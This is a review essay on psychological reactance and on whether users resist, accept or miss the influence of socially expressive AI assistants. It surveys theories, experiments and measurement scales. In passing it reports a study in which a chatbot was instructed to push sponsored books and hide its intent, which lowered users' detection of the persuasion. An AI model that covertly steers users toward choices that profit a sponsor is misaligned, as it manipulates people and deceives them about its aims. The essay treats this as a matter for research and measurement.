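# Whether Users Resist or Miss Influence from Socially Expressive AI Assistants

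## Resisting influence and missing it

Psychological reactance is the anger, negative thoughts and urge to restore one's freedom that arise when a person feels that a choice is threatened. The American psychologist Jack Brehm proposed the theory in 1966 and developed it further with Sharon Brehm in a 1981 book. *Understanding Psychological Reactance* (Steindl, Jonas and colleagues, 2015) opens with the puzzles he hoped to solve, including why a child sometimes does the reverse of what a parent orders and why propaganda so often fails. AI assistants now advise people on meals, purchases and much else, many in a friendly tone and some with a voice or a face. People may resist that advice as they would a pushy relative's, accept it knowingly, or follow it without noticing that the system was steering them.

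In *Polite But Boring?*, Cox, Wester and van Berkel (2026) asked 158 people to imagine situations such as telling a chatbot that they were having a burger, fries and a coke for dinner, and varied how the chatbot objected. One version was a direct command: "You should not eat a burger, fries, and coke." A polite version asked whether the user had considered fresh fruit, vegetables and whole grains, which could be "a delightful and nourishing choice". A third imitated a human slip, with an "um", a criticism cut short, an apology and then a milder suggestion. Other situations involved purchases. In the command version of one, the chatbot told a user considering a bigger television not to buy it and to save the money.

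The command aroused more reactance than the polite wording and left people less inclined to follow the advice. Participants were stating their intentions about an imaginary dinner, and they replied by pressing buttons with prewritten messages. The comparison doesn't show how the polite version worked. Some people may have weighed the suggestion and agreed with it, while others may have gone along without noticing any pressure.

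The warmth and hesitation in these messages are social cues, meaning features that make a system seem like a social partner. *A Taxonomy of Social Cues for Conversational Agents* (Feine, Gnewuch, Morana and colleagues, 2019) includes small talk, gender, age, gestures and facial expressions. A text chatbot can offer praise or a joke. A voice agent can also use pace and pauses, and Cox and colleagues cite an experiment with thousands of users in which interjections and filler words made people more engaged with a voice agent and more likely to comply. Robots and on-screen avatars can also nod, gesture or smile. Designers commonly add such cues to make people accept a chatbot, but *The effects of human-like social cues on social responses* (Klein, 2025) says it is still unclear whether this works in general. Theorists disagree about whether the cues reduce or increase users' resistance.

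### Brehm's theory

The theory starts from a freedom, meaning a particular thing that a person knows they may do and feels able to do, such as eating the burger. *Don't Tread on Me*, a 2026 handbook chapter by Benjamin Rosenberg and colleagues, summarises the early work behind these two conditions. Someone who could never afford a new television loses no freedom when an assistant advises against buying one, and so should feel no reactance.

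The next component is a freedom threat, which is anything that limits the behaviour without ruling it out. An outright ban eliminates the freedom and can also arouse reactance. The threat may be only implied. *Don’t touch that dial*, a study of smart thermostats, contrasts a parent who orders a child to wash the dishes with a sibling who asks to have the family car for the evening. The sibling's request isn't an order, but the other sibling may suddenly feel like going for a drive. People can react this way even to messages that could benefit them. Wording matters a good deal, and communication researchers routinely compare controlling language ("must", "ought", "should") with softer language ("perhaps", "maybe"). *Don’t Tread on Me* describes an early experiment of this type in which strongly worded messages against drinking increased students' alcohol consumption more than mild ones did.

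A person who perceives the threat then enters an unpleasant, energised state called reactance. Its strength depends on how important the freedom is and how large the threat appears, according to Steindl and colleagues. The idea that perceived threat comes before reactance was for a long time more an assumption than a finding. Zhou, Li and Dillard (2025), in *Pushing Reactance Theory*, tested this order in an online experiment on advice with 955 people and found that it fitted the data better than the logical alternatives.

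The last step is restoration. The most direct way to restore a freedom is to do the forbidden thing, which psychologists call the boomerang effect. When the United States raised its drinking age from 18 to 21, for instance, underage college students drank more. People also disparage whoever made the threat. Zemack-Rugar, Moore and Fitzsimons (2017) note that consumers often disregard assertive advertisements and think worse of the advertiser. The forbidden option also tends to become more attractive. In *Rebels for a Reason*, Schumpe and Leander (2025) suggest that this happens because people mentally link a behaviour to the goals it helps or harms, and a harmful link to one goal strengthens the helpful link to another. Ice cream, for example, seems more pleasurable when it seems worse for a diet. Much of the evidence they cite concerns risk-taking, so applying this explanation to reactance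 remains a proposal.

Pressure can boomerang even when it supports a view the person already holds. In *Attitude Change From an Implied Threat to Attitudinal Freedom*, Sensenig and Brehm (1968) had women at Duke University prepare to write essays on five issues, each believing that another student would choose which side she defended. Each woman then received a note, supposedly from that student, on whether federal aid to church-run schools should stop. The note always picked the side she already favoured. In one group it stated a preference and added "if it's all right with you", and opinions moved 1.37 points further in the favoured direction on a 31-point scale. In another group the note began "I've decided", and the women expected the same student to decide all five essays. Their opinions moved 4.17 points away from the side they had held minutes earlier. When women received the same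 blunt note but expected the student to decide only one essay, their average opinion barely changed. The women rated the blunt sender about as likeable and competent as the courteous one, which counts against the simpler explanation that they were reacting to a rude person.

Sensenig and Brehm gave some reasons why most advice does not backfire like this. The message may contain useful information, the adviser may seem expert, or the listener may not care much about the issue. In such cases reactance weakens the influence without reversing it, so an experimenter who looks only for boomerang effects will miss most of the resistance.

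Giving shopping advice is closer to what an assistant does. In *Reactance to Recommendations*, Fitzsimons and Lehmann (2004) showed students four granola bars, one of which was better than another on both taste and calories. They then told the students a health magazine's verdict on the better bar. The table gives the share of students who chose that bar in the second experiment.

| What students believed | Magazine recommended the good bar | Magazine advised against it |
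|---|---|---|
| They might receive the bar they chose | 65% | 95% |
| They might receive a bar picked at random | 75% | 44% |

The warning seems to have worked as an ordinary warning when the choice was not really the students' own, but when it was, the same words led almost everyone to choose the bar the magazine had criticised. With only ninety students across the four groups, the percentages are rough, but the theory predicts this reversal because people react against a warning only when they have a freedom to defend. A third experiment added a measure of trait reactance, a person's stable tendency to react against influence. Of the students high in it, 79% chose the good bar against the magazine's advice, compared with 36% of those low in it. The two groups did not differ reliably when the magazine recommended the bar.

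### Compliance, persuasion and reliance

Studies of AI systems measure different kinds of influence. Compliance is doing what the agent asked or advised, whatever one thinks or feels about it. Persuasion is a change in attitude, belief or confidence after a message. A person can comply without being persuaded, for example by ordering the salad to stop the assistant's nagging, or be persuaded without complying, by coming to think worse of burgers but eating one anyway. The women at Duke who received the blunt note were about to write the essay it demanded, even though their opinions were moving in the opposite direction.

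Reliance is following an AI system's advice, for example by buying whichever of two televisions it recommends. Reliance can be sensible or careless depending on how good the advice is, and counting how often people follow the system does not distinguish between the two. A social cue could also affect one measure of influence without affecting the others, so a finding about compliance cannot be applied to persuasion without further evidence.

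### Influence that goes unperceived

Reactance begins with a perceived threat, so people who perceive no attempt to influence them have nothing to resist. People also oppose a message more when they think its source is set on persuading them. *The Curious Case of Behavioral Backlash* reports five experiments in which brand names moved people's behaviour in the direction the brand suggests, while slogans moved it in the opposite direction. The name Walmart, which people associate with saving money, reduced their later spending, but the company's slogan, "Save money. Live better," increased it. The name and the slogan carry much the same message, but people regard slogans, unlike brand names, as persuasion tactics.

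But people may perceive an attempt to influence them without being able to report it. The same experiments trace the backlash against slogans to a nonconscious goal of correcting for bias. In *Nonconscious relationship reactance*, Chartrand, Dalton and Fitzsimons (2007) flashed the name of a controlling partner or relative too briefly for participants to see it consciously. Participants then pursued a goal opposed to that person's wishes, without awareness or intent. Both findings deserve some caution because they come from priming research, where other laboratories have often failed to reproduce well-known results. They also involve cues that people had already learned to connect with pressure, such as a sales slogan or an overbearing relative. Users have had little chance to form such a connection with an assistant's choice of adjectives or the order of its suggestions. It is safer to claim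 that influence a person does not perceive at any level arouses no reactance, and that influence a person cannot report will usually arouse little.

### Four outcomes

In the dinner example, where the assistant favours salad, there are four possible outcomes, depending on whether the user notices the attempt to influence them and whether it changes anything.

| Outcome | What happens at dinner | Reactance |
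|---|---|---|
| Noticed and resisted | The user sees the push, bristles and orders the burger | Usually raised |
| Noticed and accepted | The user sees the push and orders the salad | Usually low |
| Unnoticed and effective | The user orders the salad because of the assistant's wording and thinks it was their own idea | Low |
| Unnoticed and without effect | The wording passes the user by, and the burger arrives as planned | Low |

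Little reactance is therefore consistent with three of the four outcomes. It may occasionally be consistent with the first too, because people can reject advice calmly. Fitzsimons and Lehmann found no significant shift in students' choices or satisfaction when the verdict on the granola bars came from a stranger at a shopping-mall taste test. The students seem to have disregarded the stranger's opinion.

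*Emotional Expression in Persuasion by Quadruped Virtual Agents* (2026) tested whether four-legged on-screen agents could influence people in tasks involving trash disposal, feeding and smartphone use. Average reactance stayed between 1.81 and 2.88 on a seven-point scale and did not differ significantly between conditions in any task. The conditions did differ in how well participants understood what the animal wanted and in what they then did. The low reactance scores make strong resistance unlikely, but they do not show whether participants who did what the animal wanted had understood the request and agreed to it, or had responded without recognising it as a request.

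Separating those cases requires a direct test of whether people notice that a system is steering their choice, which a reactance questionnaire does not provide. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants chose a book, in some conditions with a chatbot's help. When the chatbot was instructed to push sponsored titles, 17.9% of participants detected the persuasion, compared with 9.5% when it was also instructed to conceal its intent. Most of the others missed the persuasion, but their individual answers can't show whether it changed their choice, since someone who picked a sponsored book may have wanted it anyway. Estimating how many choices the chatbot changed requires a comparison with people who met no persuasion.

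Acceptance after noticing is hard to interpret. Often it is reasoned agreement. Students rated their satisfaction with the decision at 8.8 out of 10 when the magazine had recommended the good granola bar, and at 4.7 when it had advised against it, and a user who asked for help with eating better may welcome firm advice about the fries. But people also stop resisting for reasons largely unrelated to the merits of the advice. In a study that *Don't Tread on Me* describes, participants who felt uncertain beforehand reacted no more strongly to a controlling message than to a supportive one. People who repeatedly fail to restore a freedom may give up and feel defeated, and their reactance then fades. Steindl and colleagues also report that people rationalise a restriction that is sure to take effect but resist one that may not. A user who takes the salad without complaint could be doing so for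 any of these reasons. It would help to know whether they understood the assistant's aim, felt able to refuse, and would choose the salad again with the assistant switched off.

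## Theories of how human-like cues change resistance

When an assistant objects to the burger in a warm, human voice, the user might hear a command from someone, a tip from a friend, a sales pitch or the output of a machine with nothing to gain. Each interpretation has its own theory of resistance, and the theories disagree about whether human-like cues would make the user more or less likely to resist.

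### The media equation and social agency

Reeves and Nass (1996), in *The Media Equation*, argued that people apply to computers and television the same social rules they use with one another. They took published findings about how people treat each other and reran the experiments with a computer in place of one of the people. In one experiment, 22 daily computer users learned 20 facts from a desktop machine that showed only text and buttons. After a short test, the machine displayed a message praising its own performance. Half the participants then evaluated the session on that machine and half on another across the room. Those who stayed at the first machine gave it better ratings on 20 of 22 adjectives, and their ratings varied less, much as people give kinder and more uniform answers when someone asks about himself. All of them later denied that they would ever be polite to a computer.

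Reeves and Nass argued that people evolved to respond socially, without thinking, to anything that behaves socially, because for nearly all of human history any such thing was a person. In their view, treating a machine as a mere tool takes effort that is hard to sustain when people are tired or distracted. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, likewise described people as "mindlessly" applying social rules to computers. Researchers usually call this the "computers are social actors" paradigm. It doesn't require anyone to believe that the machine is human.

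The same reasoning applies to resentment. According to Reeves and Nass, users take a machine's bad manners as offensive social incompetence rather than a technical fault. If a computer instead of a parent orders a child to wash the dishes, the theory predicts that people will resent the computer's order too.

It is less clear that a more human-like computer would arouse more resentment. When Reeves and Nass repeated the politeness experiment with recorded human speech, participants were only as polite as they had been with text. This suggests that a few words are enough to start the social response and that a face would add little.

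Social agency theory holds that more human-like cues bring stronger responses. Jackson and Williams (2021), in *A Theory of Social Agency for Human-Robot Interaction*, describe its use in educational psychology, where researchers proposed that a human-like voice leads students to treat a computer lesson as a conversation and so to try harder to understand it. Researchers on persuasive technology predicted that more cues would also bring more resistance, because the demands of a machine that seems like a social actor with its own aims should feel more like somebody's demands. *Don’t touch that dial* includes this prediction and lists a human-like face, facial expressions and speech among the relevant cues. *The influence of social cues in persuasive social robots on psychological reactance* reports supporting results from robots.

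Jackson and Williams object to treating human likeness as a measure of social agency. They call something a social agent if it can interact, act autonomously, adapt, and do things that raise or lower another's standing. By that standard, a plain-text assistant that argues with the user could have more social agency than a smiling avatar reading from a script. Adding a face to an assistant in an experiment may therefore change its social agency very little.

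Recent findings also challenge the underlying paradigm, Computers Are Social Actors (CASA). *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), a direct replication, did not find the social response that participants showed in 1994. *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect* reports that adults aged 18 to 29 no longer show the effect, while older adults do, particularly those between 43 and 51. *The Artificial Personality Model* (2026) nevertheless holds that the core assumption remains valid, except possibly for desktop computers. *The Tool-to-Entity Threshold* (2026) more usefully proposes asking which features make a computer a social actor again.

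If a plain desktop program no longer sets off the social response, added human-like cues could matter more than Reeves and Nass allowed. Still, Klein's meta-analysis found that such cues in text chatbots produce only a small but reliable increase in social responses, according to *LLMs can persuade only psychologically susceptible humans on societal issues* (Carrillo, Citraro and colleagues, 2026). The cues affected feelings, rapport and trust more than behaviour. *Automated social presence in artificial agents* (Juquelier, Hazée and colleagues, 2026) pooled 165 studies with 54,917 participants on agents that give the impression of a social presence, and describes the findings in this literature as mixed.

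### Politeness and liking

Politeness theory, developed by the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson, is based on "face", the public standing that people want others to respect. Face includes the wish to be liked and the wish to act without interference. An order not to buy a television goes against the second wish, which makes it very close to a freedom threat. Speakers soften such an order by asking a question, hedging or apologising, which shows that they still regard the choice as the listener's.

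A warm voice or a friendly face might also reduce resistance without any change in the words. Carrillo and colleagues argue that a chatbot that seems human can appear warmer and more credible, reduce defensive processing and change how users interpret the same content. Users should therefore feel less threatened by an adviser they like, show less reactance and comply more. One model of how people accept persuasive robots uses trust and liking to predict both reactance and compliance. *Pardon the rude robot*, an experiment cited by Cox and colleagues, reports in its subtitle that social cues "diminish reactance to high controlling language". Social agency theory predicts the opposite.

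Liking does not guarantee compliance, though. In the experiments by Chartrand and colleagues, the names of controlling partners and relatives provoked opposition even though these people were close to the participants. Friendliness may also produce compliance for the wrong reason. Reeves and Nass thought that users would hesitate to replace an on-screen helper they had tired of, for fear of hurting its feelings. A user with the same scruple might take the salad just to avoid being slightly rude.

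### Recognising a persuasion attempt

Friestad and Wright (1994), in *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, proposed that people develop personal knowledge of persuaders' goals and tactics and how to deal with them. A shopper who has learnt that "only two left in stock" is a sales tactic will read it differently from one who hasn't. Isaac and Calder (2025), in *Thirty years of persuasion knowledge research*, define this knowledge as literacy in common marketing tactics, plus assumptions about what marketers hope to achieve with them. Friestad and Wright's model also includes what the target knows about the topic and the particular persuader, and what the persuader knows about the target.

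Friestad and Wright describe the response with the word "cope", which is broader than "resist". A shopper may recognise a discount as a tactic and still take it gladly. Later researchers have often assumed that recognition leads to reactance. It may do so when the tactic seems unfair or the aim unwelcome, but the original model also allows for influence that people notice and accept.

On this account, the effect of a cue depends much more on what it brings to mind and how much attention the user can spare than on how human it looks. A few jokes before a recommendation might pass for friendliness and hide the assistant's aim, or they might remind the user of a car salesman and reveal it. The lecture notes *Persuasion and attitude change* summarise work by Campbell and Kirmani (2000) in which people's inferences about a persuader's motive depended on how readily the motive came to mind and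 how much mental capacity they had free. A lively conversation could use up some of that capacity. The book-choice experiment, in which concealment lowered detection, fits this account.

The model also implies that a cue's effect should change over time. People learn to recognize tactics by encountering them, so praise that sounds sincere in a user's first week with an assistant may sound like a technique by the tenth. A single-session experiment would not detect this change.

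### Machines without a motive

Adding a face or a personality to a machine might make users more suspicious of its advice. A person who recommends the expensive television may want a commission, but users may have less reason to suspect a plain machine of such a motive. This account is more an inference from scattered findings than a worked-out theory. Reeves and Nass mention good evidence that people answer sensitive questions more truthfully to a computer than to another person. Carrillo and colleagues describe a perception of language models as superior systems that provide factual, unbiased knowledge, and worry that users who hold it will defer to the output with little scrutiny.

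*Don't touch that dial* describes a similar finding from an experiment by Ehrenbrink and colleagues with a voice-controlled smart television. An error aroused less reactance when the television displayed what it had misheard. The display may have helped by showing users that nothing had deliberately obstructed them, or it may simply have made the problem easier to fix.

A weak point in this account is that somebody usually does have a motive, since the company that runs the assistant may earn money when the user buys something. Users can overlook this. When Reeves and Nass asked participants whether they had considered the programmer while evaluating the machine, none said yes. If plain text arouses less suspicion only because people forget the company, their low suspicion is a mistake, and reminding them of the company should make them more suspicious.

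An agent that seems to have no aims may also be less persuasive. In *The Illusion of Agency*, Midden and Ham (2012) asked whether a social robot persuades less when people think it has little agency. If it does, an experimenter who removes the human-like cues may see reactance fall because the agent has less influence to resist.

### One joke with opposite effects

These mechanisms can operate at the same time, and the clearest example comes from an experiment on humour that did not involve AI. In April 2021, Richards, Curcio and Hall (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Quip*, showed 190 Americans who were not yet fully vaccinated a Twitter post that appeared to come from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The post either asked readers to "please choose" a COVID-19 vaccine or told them they "MUST" get one. It also contained either a neutral sentence about the vaccine's effectiveness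 or a joke that anyone who had survived an arcade ball pit as a child need not worry about what was in the vaccine.

The forceful wording raised the average freedom threat from 3.09 to 3.97 on a seven-point scale. The joke neither changed this rating on its own nor softened the effect of the word "must". But it did affect reactance, which the researchers measured as anger and negative thoughts. People who found the post funnier reported less reactance, and the joke lowered reactance by about 0.17 standard deviations by making the post seem funnier. Among people who found the post equally funny, however, those who had seen the joke reported about 0.33 standard deviations more reactance. Richards and colleagues suspect that the joke made the agency look flippant and disrespectful towards people with doubts, although they didn't measure this.

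For the polite wording, adding the two paths gives a net increase in reactance of about 0.16. Richards and colleagues call the joke a "net detriment". For the forceful wording, the same estimates imply a direct increase of only about 0.05 and a decrease through amusement of about 0.11, which nearly cancel. The difference between the two wordings could easily be chance, and in a sample this small, a net effect of 0.16 is hard to tell from zero. An experimenter who compared only the average reactance with and without the joke could well have concluded that humour has no effect.

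The paths are less certain than the overall comparison. The researchers assigned the joke at random but could not assign amusement, and people who already liked the vaccine may have laughed more easily and been less angry anyway. The study also tested only one joke, from a government agency in a pandemic. Still, it makes it plausible that a chatbot's joke could please and irritate users at the same time. In the study, anger also rose without people feeling that their freedom was under greater threat, and Richards and colleagues point out that some theorists would not call this reactance.

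### Two routes to persuasion

Other models describe how people process advice rather than how they see the adviser. In the elaboration likelihood model, people who are motivated and able to think hard about the arguments do so, which is called the central route. Otherwise they take the peripheral route and go by surface features, such as the speaker's attractiveness or the number of arguments. Attitudes formed this way tend to be less lasting. The heuristic-systematic model similarly separates careful analysis from mental shortcuts such as "experts can be trusted", but in this model people can use both at once. In a rival theory, the Unimodel, people use a single process to weigh all evidence, including both a confident voice and a price comparison.

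A chatbot can influence users by either route, because it offers reasons and counterarguments to those who want them and fluent, confident, polite language to those barely paying attention. Carrillo and colleagues had 770 Italian adults hold four weekly conversations with a language model on climate change, misinformation or maths anxiety. Participants' convictions changed little overall. Those more susceptible to changing their opinions tended to trust AI more, which looks like a shortcut, but also to enjoy effortful thinking, which suggests that the arguments mattered. Participants estimated their own opinion changes, so this pattern is only suggestive.

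Two-route models suggest that cues persuade most when the user cares little about the choice, but they do not predict whether a cue will raise or lower reactance. In Brehm's theory, reactance is strongest when the threatened freedom matters to the user. A friendly voice might therefore persuade a user to buy the washing-up liquid an assistant recommends, but have no effect or cause annoyance when the user is choosing a house. In the robot study mentioned earlier, cues increased reactance more when people felt involved in the task, which is hard to explain if cues are only shortcuts for inattentive people.

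All these theories assume that a researcher can decide what the persuader says, but generative systems compose their own messages. *Understanding Persuasive Interactions between Generative Social Agents and Humans* (Vonschallen, Schmiedel and Eyssel, 2026) therefore proposes a knowledge-based persuasion model. In this model, the agent's knowledge of itself (its role and personality), the user and the situation shapes what it says and how it says it, which in turn shapes the user's attitudes and behaviour. Researchers can change this knowledge, for instance through the instructions they give the system, and then observe the resulting messages.

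In a preliminary test, 113 people talked to a GPT-4-based agent about how to divide resources in fitness, nutrition and investment scenarios. Giving the agent information about the user or the situation made people follow its recommendations more, mainly because they thought better of the agent and then of its message. Instructing the agent to be extraverted, assertive and expressive had no significant effect. Vonschallen and colleagues warn that the personality instructions were a weak manipulation and the sample was small, so this is poor evidence that personality doesn't matter.

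The model does not include reactance among its outcomes. If people were annoyed that an agent knew their eating habits, the annoyance could appear only as a worse opinion of the agent or as lower compliance. The model is useful here mainly as a warning about experiments. Telling a generative chatbot to "be warm" may change its arguments as well as its tone, and a researcher who doesn't read the transcripts could attribute the arguments' effect to the tone.

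### Predictions and tests

The table shows what each theory implies will happen when a designer adds human-like cues to the same advice. Some entries extend the theories beyond their original claims, especially the entries on detection, which is central only to the persuasion knowledge model.

| Account | Freedom threat | Reactance | Compliance | Detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Media equation | Little change from plain text | Little change | Little change | No clear prediction |
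| Social agency theory | Higher, especially with controlling language | Higher | Lower if reactance outweighs social pressure to agree | No clear prediction |
| Politeness and liking | Lower | Lower | Higher | No clear prediction |
| Persuasion knowledge, when the cue hides the aim | Lower | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Persuasion knowledge, when the cue reveals the aim | Higher | Higher | Usually lower | Higher |
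| Machine without a motive | Higher | Higher | Lower | Higher |

If a face increased reactance, that would count against the politeness account but would not show which of the other accounts was right. Varying the assistant's wording would help to distinguish them. Social agency theory predicts that a face increases reactance a lot when the assistant says "you must" and only a little when it says "perhaps you could", because the face adds force to a demand. If users resent the face because it suggests a hidden motive, they should be wary of the gentle suggestion as well. The politeness account predicts that a friendly face reduces reactance most with "you must", because that wording is more threatening.

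Telling half the users that the assistant earns a commission would distinguish other pairs of theories. If a friendly assistant persuades people because they like it, it should keep some of its advantage over plain text after the disclosure. If it persuades them by hiding its aim, the advantage should disappear. If plain text has the advantage because it seems to have no motive, the disclosure should remove that advantage too, since users would know that a company profits either way. Social agency theory gives no reason to expect the commission to change the effect of a face.

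A null result would be the hardest to interpret, as the humour study shows. The cues might do nothing, as the media equation would suggest for anything beyond plain text, or liking and irritation might have cancelled out. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need to measure freedom threat, liking and detection separately. They could also use Reeves and Nass's method and have half the users rate the assistant on a different device. If those users reported more anger, the others had probably been too polite to complain to the assistant itself.

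## How resistance and unnoticed influence are measured

For nearly forty years, researchers mostly inferred reactance from its supposed effects. When a message failed or backfired, they often blamed reactance, although the message might simply have been unconvincing. Brehm himself thought nobody could measure reactance directly. Reynolds-Tylus (2019), in *Psychological Reactance and Persuasive Health Communication*, credits communication researchers with changing this.

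### Threat, anger and negative thoughts

In 2005 Dillard and Shen tested whether reactance consists of silently arguing against a message, anger, both acting separately, or an inseparable mix of the two. They used one message promoting flossing and another urging students to drink less alcohol. The mix fitted the data best for both messages, and an index combining anger and negative thoughts accounted for the whole effect of the freedom threat on attitudes and intentions. A later meta-analysis of 20 studies also favoured the mix, according to Reynolds-Tylus.

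The freedom threat comes first in this model, and researchers measure it separately because a message can annoy people for other reasons, such as bad grammar or an ugly font. People rate how far they agree with four statements, which say that the message:

- threatened their freedom to choose
- tried to decide for them
- tried to manipulate them
- put pressure on them

Researchers measure anger by asking participants to rate how irritated, angry, annoyed and aggravated the message made them feel. Negative thoughts are harder to score. In Dillard and Shen's method, participants write down what they thought while reading. Trained coders split the text into single thoughts, remove feelings and anything irrelevant, and label the rest as supportive, neutral or negative. The score is the number of negative thoughts. A user told not to eat a burger might write "Who asked you?", which is easy to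 label, but "Is this claim true?" could express either doubt or curiosity. Some researchers therefore ask participants to label their own thoughts. Counting also inflates the scores of people who write a lot, since someone with two negative thoughts among fifty scores higher than someone whose only thought was negative.

The quicker method is a rating scale, with statements such as "The thoughts I had about this message were negative." It needs no coders, but it relies on people to sum up their own thinking. In 2019 Reynolds-Tylus noted that nobody had systematically checked whether it works as well as thought listing. Some large studies don't measure thoughts at all. *Does Reactance against Cigarette Warning Labels Matter*, a survey of smokers in four countries, measured only anger because coding thousands of written answers in several languages was impractical.

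Anger ratings and thought counts have different units, so researchers usually standardise them before averaging. They subtract the sample's average from each person's score and divide the result by the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores spread. Richards and colleagues did this in their vaccine study, although they used rating scales for both parts. Suppose users who have just read the chatbot's order about the burger average 2.5 on a seven-point anger scale (standard deviation 1.5) and list one negative thought on average (standard deviation 1). Three invented users would score as follows.

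| User | Anger | Negative thoughts | Anger, standardised | Thoughts, standardised | Reactance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 2 | +1.0 | +1.0 | +1.0 |
| B | 1.0 | 3 | −1.0 | +2.0 | +0.5 |
| C | 1.0 | 0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 |

User B reported no anger but argued silently with the chatbot, so their score is above average. A score of zero means average reactance for this sample, not an absence of reactance, and the average would still be zero if the chatbot had infuriated everyone. Researchers can use standardised scores to rank people and compare groups within one experiment, but they need the raw averages to see how much reactance there was.

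### Other questionnaires

The Salzburg State Reactance Scale grew out of research on unwelcome requests and restrictions. Steindl and colleagues list some of the earlier items it draws on, including "How restricted would you feel in your freedom of choice?" and a question about how irritating a request would be. *Salzburger State Reactance Scale (SSR Scale)* describes three parts: the experience of reactance, aggressive intentions and negative attitudes. The aggressive intentions part is useful because it covers an urge to retaliate, which Dillard and Shen's items leave out.

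The first part, however, mixes feeling restricted with feeling irritated, so its score cannot show whether one led to the other. Besser, Zeigler-Hill and Gertner Moryossef (2026) likewise merged freedom threat and reactance into a single index of resistance in *Recognition and Resistance as Dual Pathways in Self-Relevant Advertising*. A merged index is useful for predicting whether people will like an advertisement, but much less useful for explaining why they dislike it. Scores on the Salzburg scale were also moderately related to judgements of fairness, so an assistant that seemed unfair might raise scores without threatening anyone's freedom to choose.

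One questionnaire for human-computer interaction has four items on anger, four on antipathy towards the system and five on autonomy. Researchers can use it with a new product by changing little more than the product's name. To check it, its developers had 24 people carry out tasks with Siri, Cortana and Google Now. The combined score correlated strongly with Dillard and Shen's method (0.81), but the antipathy items correlated only 0.47 with the listed negative thoughts. The developers suspected that their strongly worded items missed milder objections. Most users' objections to a polite assistant are probably of this milder kind.

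Hong's Psychological Reactance Scale measures trait reactance. Its 11-item version includes "Regulations trigger a sense of resistance in me" and "I consider advice from others to be an intrusion". In *The Benefits of Considering Psychological Reactance as Users' Personality Trait*, Ehrenbrink proposed using the scale to profile users of services such as personal assistants. The total score is reasonably consistent, but *Reactance, Decisional Procrastination, and Hesitation* cites an analysis in which the four subscales had reliabilities of only 0.48 to 0.63, below the usual minimum of 0.70. The two-item subscale for reactance to advice and recommendations, which is the closest to what an assistant does, had the lowest reliability. So an assistant that adjusted its tone to a user's answers on those two items would often misjudge the user.

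None of these scales separates people who accept a restriction from people who have given up fighting it. LMU Munich's *Measuring Psychological Reactance in a Changing World* describes a preliminary 35-item scale that might help, because it also includes questions about whether people feel able to act against the restriction.

### From forceful wording to failed persuasion

*Words that trigger* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2025) pooled 35 studies of health messages, with 10,658 participants, to test the whole chain from threatening language to failed persuasion. The findings generally fit the theory, although results varied significantly between studies and depended partly on participants' age and gender. *Forceful language makes people resist health advice* (Petrova, 2026) found that forceful wording made people feel more threatened, and that those who felt more threatened reported more reactance.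 People who reported more reactance were consistently less persuaded, but this link was relatively weak. It also found that adding more forceful features did not predict a stronger sense of threat.

A second meta-analysis, *Message effects on psychological reactance* (2025), covers 33 studies and estimates the strength of some of these links. Forceful language correlated with reactance at 0.20, which corresponds to a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations between people who read forceful and mild messages. It correlated with anger alone at 0.21, and anger correlated with persuasion at −0.23.

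Multiplying the last two figures gives a rough estimate of how much persuasion a forceful message loses through anger: about −0.05, or a tenth of a standard deviation. An experiment would need more than 1,500 people in each group to reliably detect a difference that small. A study with a hundred people per group could therefore find a clear rise in reactance and no change in what people do, and both results could be correct.

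The calculation assumes that anger causes the failure to persuade. These experiments cannot establish that, because researchers cannot assign anger at random, just as they could not assign amusement in the vaccine study. There is good evidence that forceful wording makes people feel threatened and annoyed, but weaker evidence that they reject the message because they are annoyed.

### What a low score means

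In *Reactance to Social Authority in a Sugar Reduction Informational Video* (Hachaturyan, Adam and colleagues, 2021), 4,013 adults in the United Kingdom each watched one animated video. Three of the videos advised eating less sugar, with a child, her mother or a doctor as narrator. The other videos were about sunscreen and earthquakes. The table gives average scores on five-point scales, where 1 means "strongly disagree" and 2 means "disagree".

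| Video | Freedom threat | Reactance |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquakes | 1.46 | 1.56 |
| Sunscreen | 1.83 | 1.76 |
| Sugar, child narrator | 2.28 | 1.99 |
| Sugar, mother narrator | 2.34 | 2.03 |
| Sugar, doctor narrator | 2.20 | 1.95 |

The sugar videos aroused significantly more reactance than the others, yet their viewers on average still disagreed with statements that the video had annoyed them or given them negative thoughts. The earthquake video gave no health advice and scored 1.56, so a message can score above 1 even when it gives viewers nothing to resist. The viewers were not unusually docile, since all five groups averaged between 2.97 and 2.99 on Hong's trait scale, almost exactly the midpoint. People can describe themselves as fairly resistant to influence and still report very little resistance to a particular message.

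When the developers of the human-computer interaction questionnaire described a smart home in mild terms, 40% of readers gave it the lowest possible antipathy score, so a friendlier description could not have lowered their scores. A comparison between a warm assistant and a neutral one has the same problem if neither is pushy, because many users will already be at the bottom of the scale. If the two averages are equal, the scale may have been unable to register a difference.

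Unnoticed influence is a more serious problem because the threat scale measures only what people perceived. A user who never suspects that the assistant is steering them towards the salad will disagree that it "tried to manipulate me", and will probably disagree with the other three threat items too. A researcher or company would be wrong to take the resulting low score as evidence that the assistant left its users free to choose.

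The manipulation item can also mislead in the other direction. Someone might spot a sales tactic, find it harmless and feel free to ignore it. On a seven-point scale, this user could answer 7 to the manipulation item and 1 to the other three, for an average of 2.5. Another user who felt mildly pressured but suspected nothing might answer 2, 3, 2 and 3, which also averages 2.5. The average therefore doesn't distinguish noticing influence from feeling threatened by it. *Receptive to an authoritative voice*, a study of nutrition messages, avoided this problem by using items about having something forced on one, being pressured and losing a choice, with no mention of manipulation. Researchers can then ask about manipulation separately.

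Physical measures such as heart rate can reveal annoyance that people are reluctant to admit, but not influence they haven't noticed, because a user who hasn't noticed any steering has no reason to be angry about it. Steindl and colleagues describe experiments in which people imagined being unable to view a flat they might have wanted to rent. Their heart rate rose immediately if the restriction seemed illegitimate, but only after a delay if they heard reasons for it, so a researcher who stopped recording too early could miss the delayed reaction. Excitement also raises heart rate, so a rise doesn't necessarily indicate annoyance.

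### Choices, returns and detection

Counting choices is a better way to measure unnoticed influence because it doesn't depend on what people can report. Suppose 40 of 100 users choose a promoted book after talking to an assistant that favours it, compared with 25 of 100 who talk to a neutral one. The assistant has raised the book's share by 15 points. It may have persuaded 15 people and put off nobody, or persuaded 20 and irritated 5 into choosing something else, so reactance can't be detected from the total alone.

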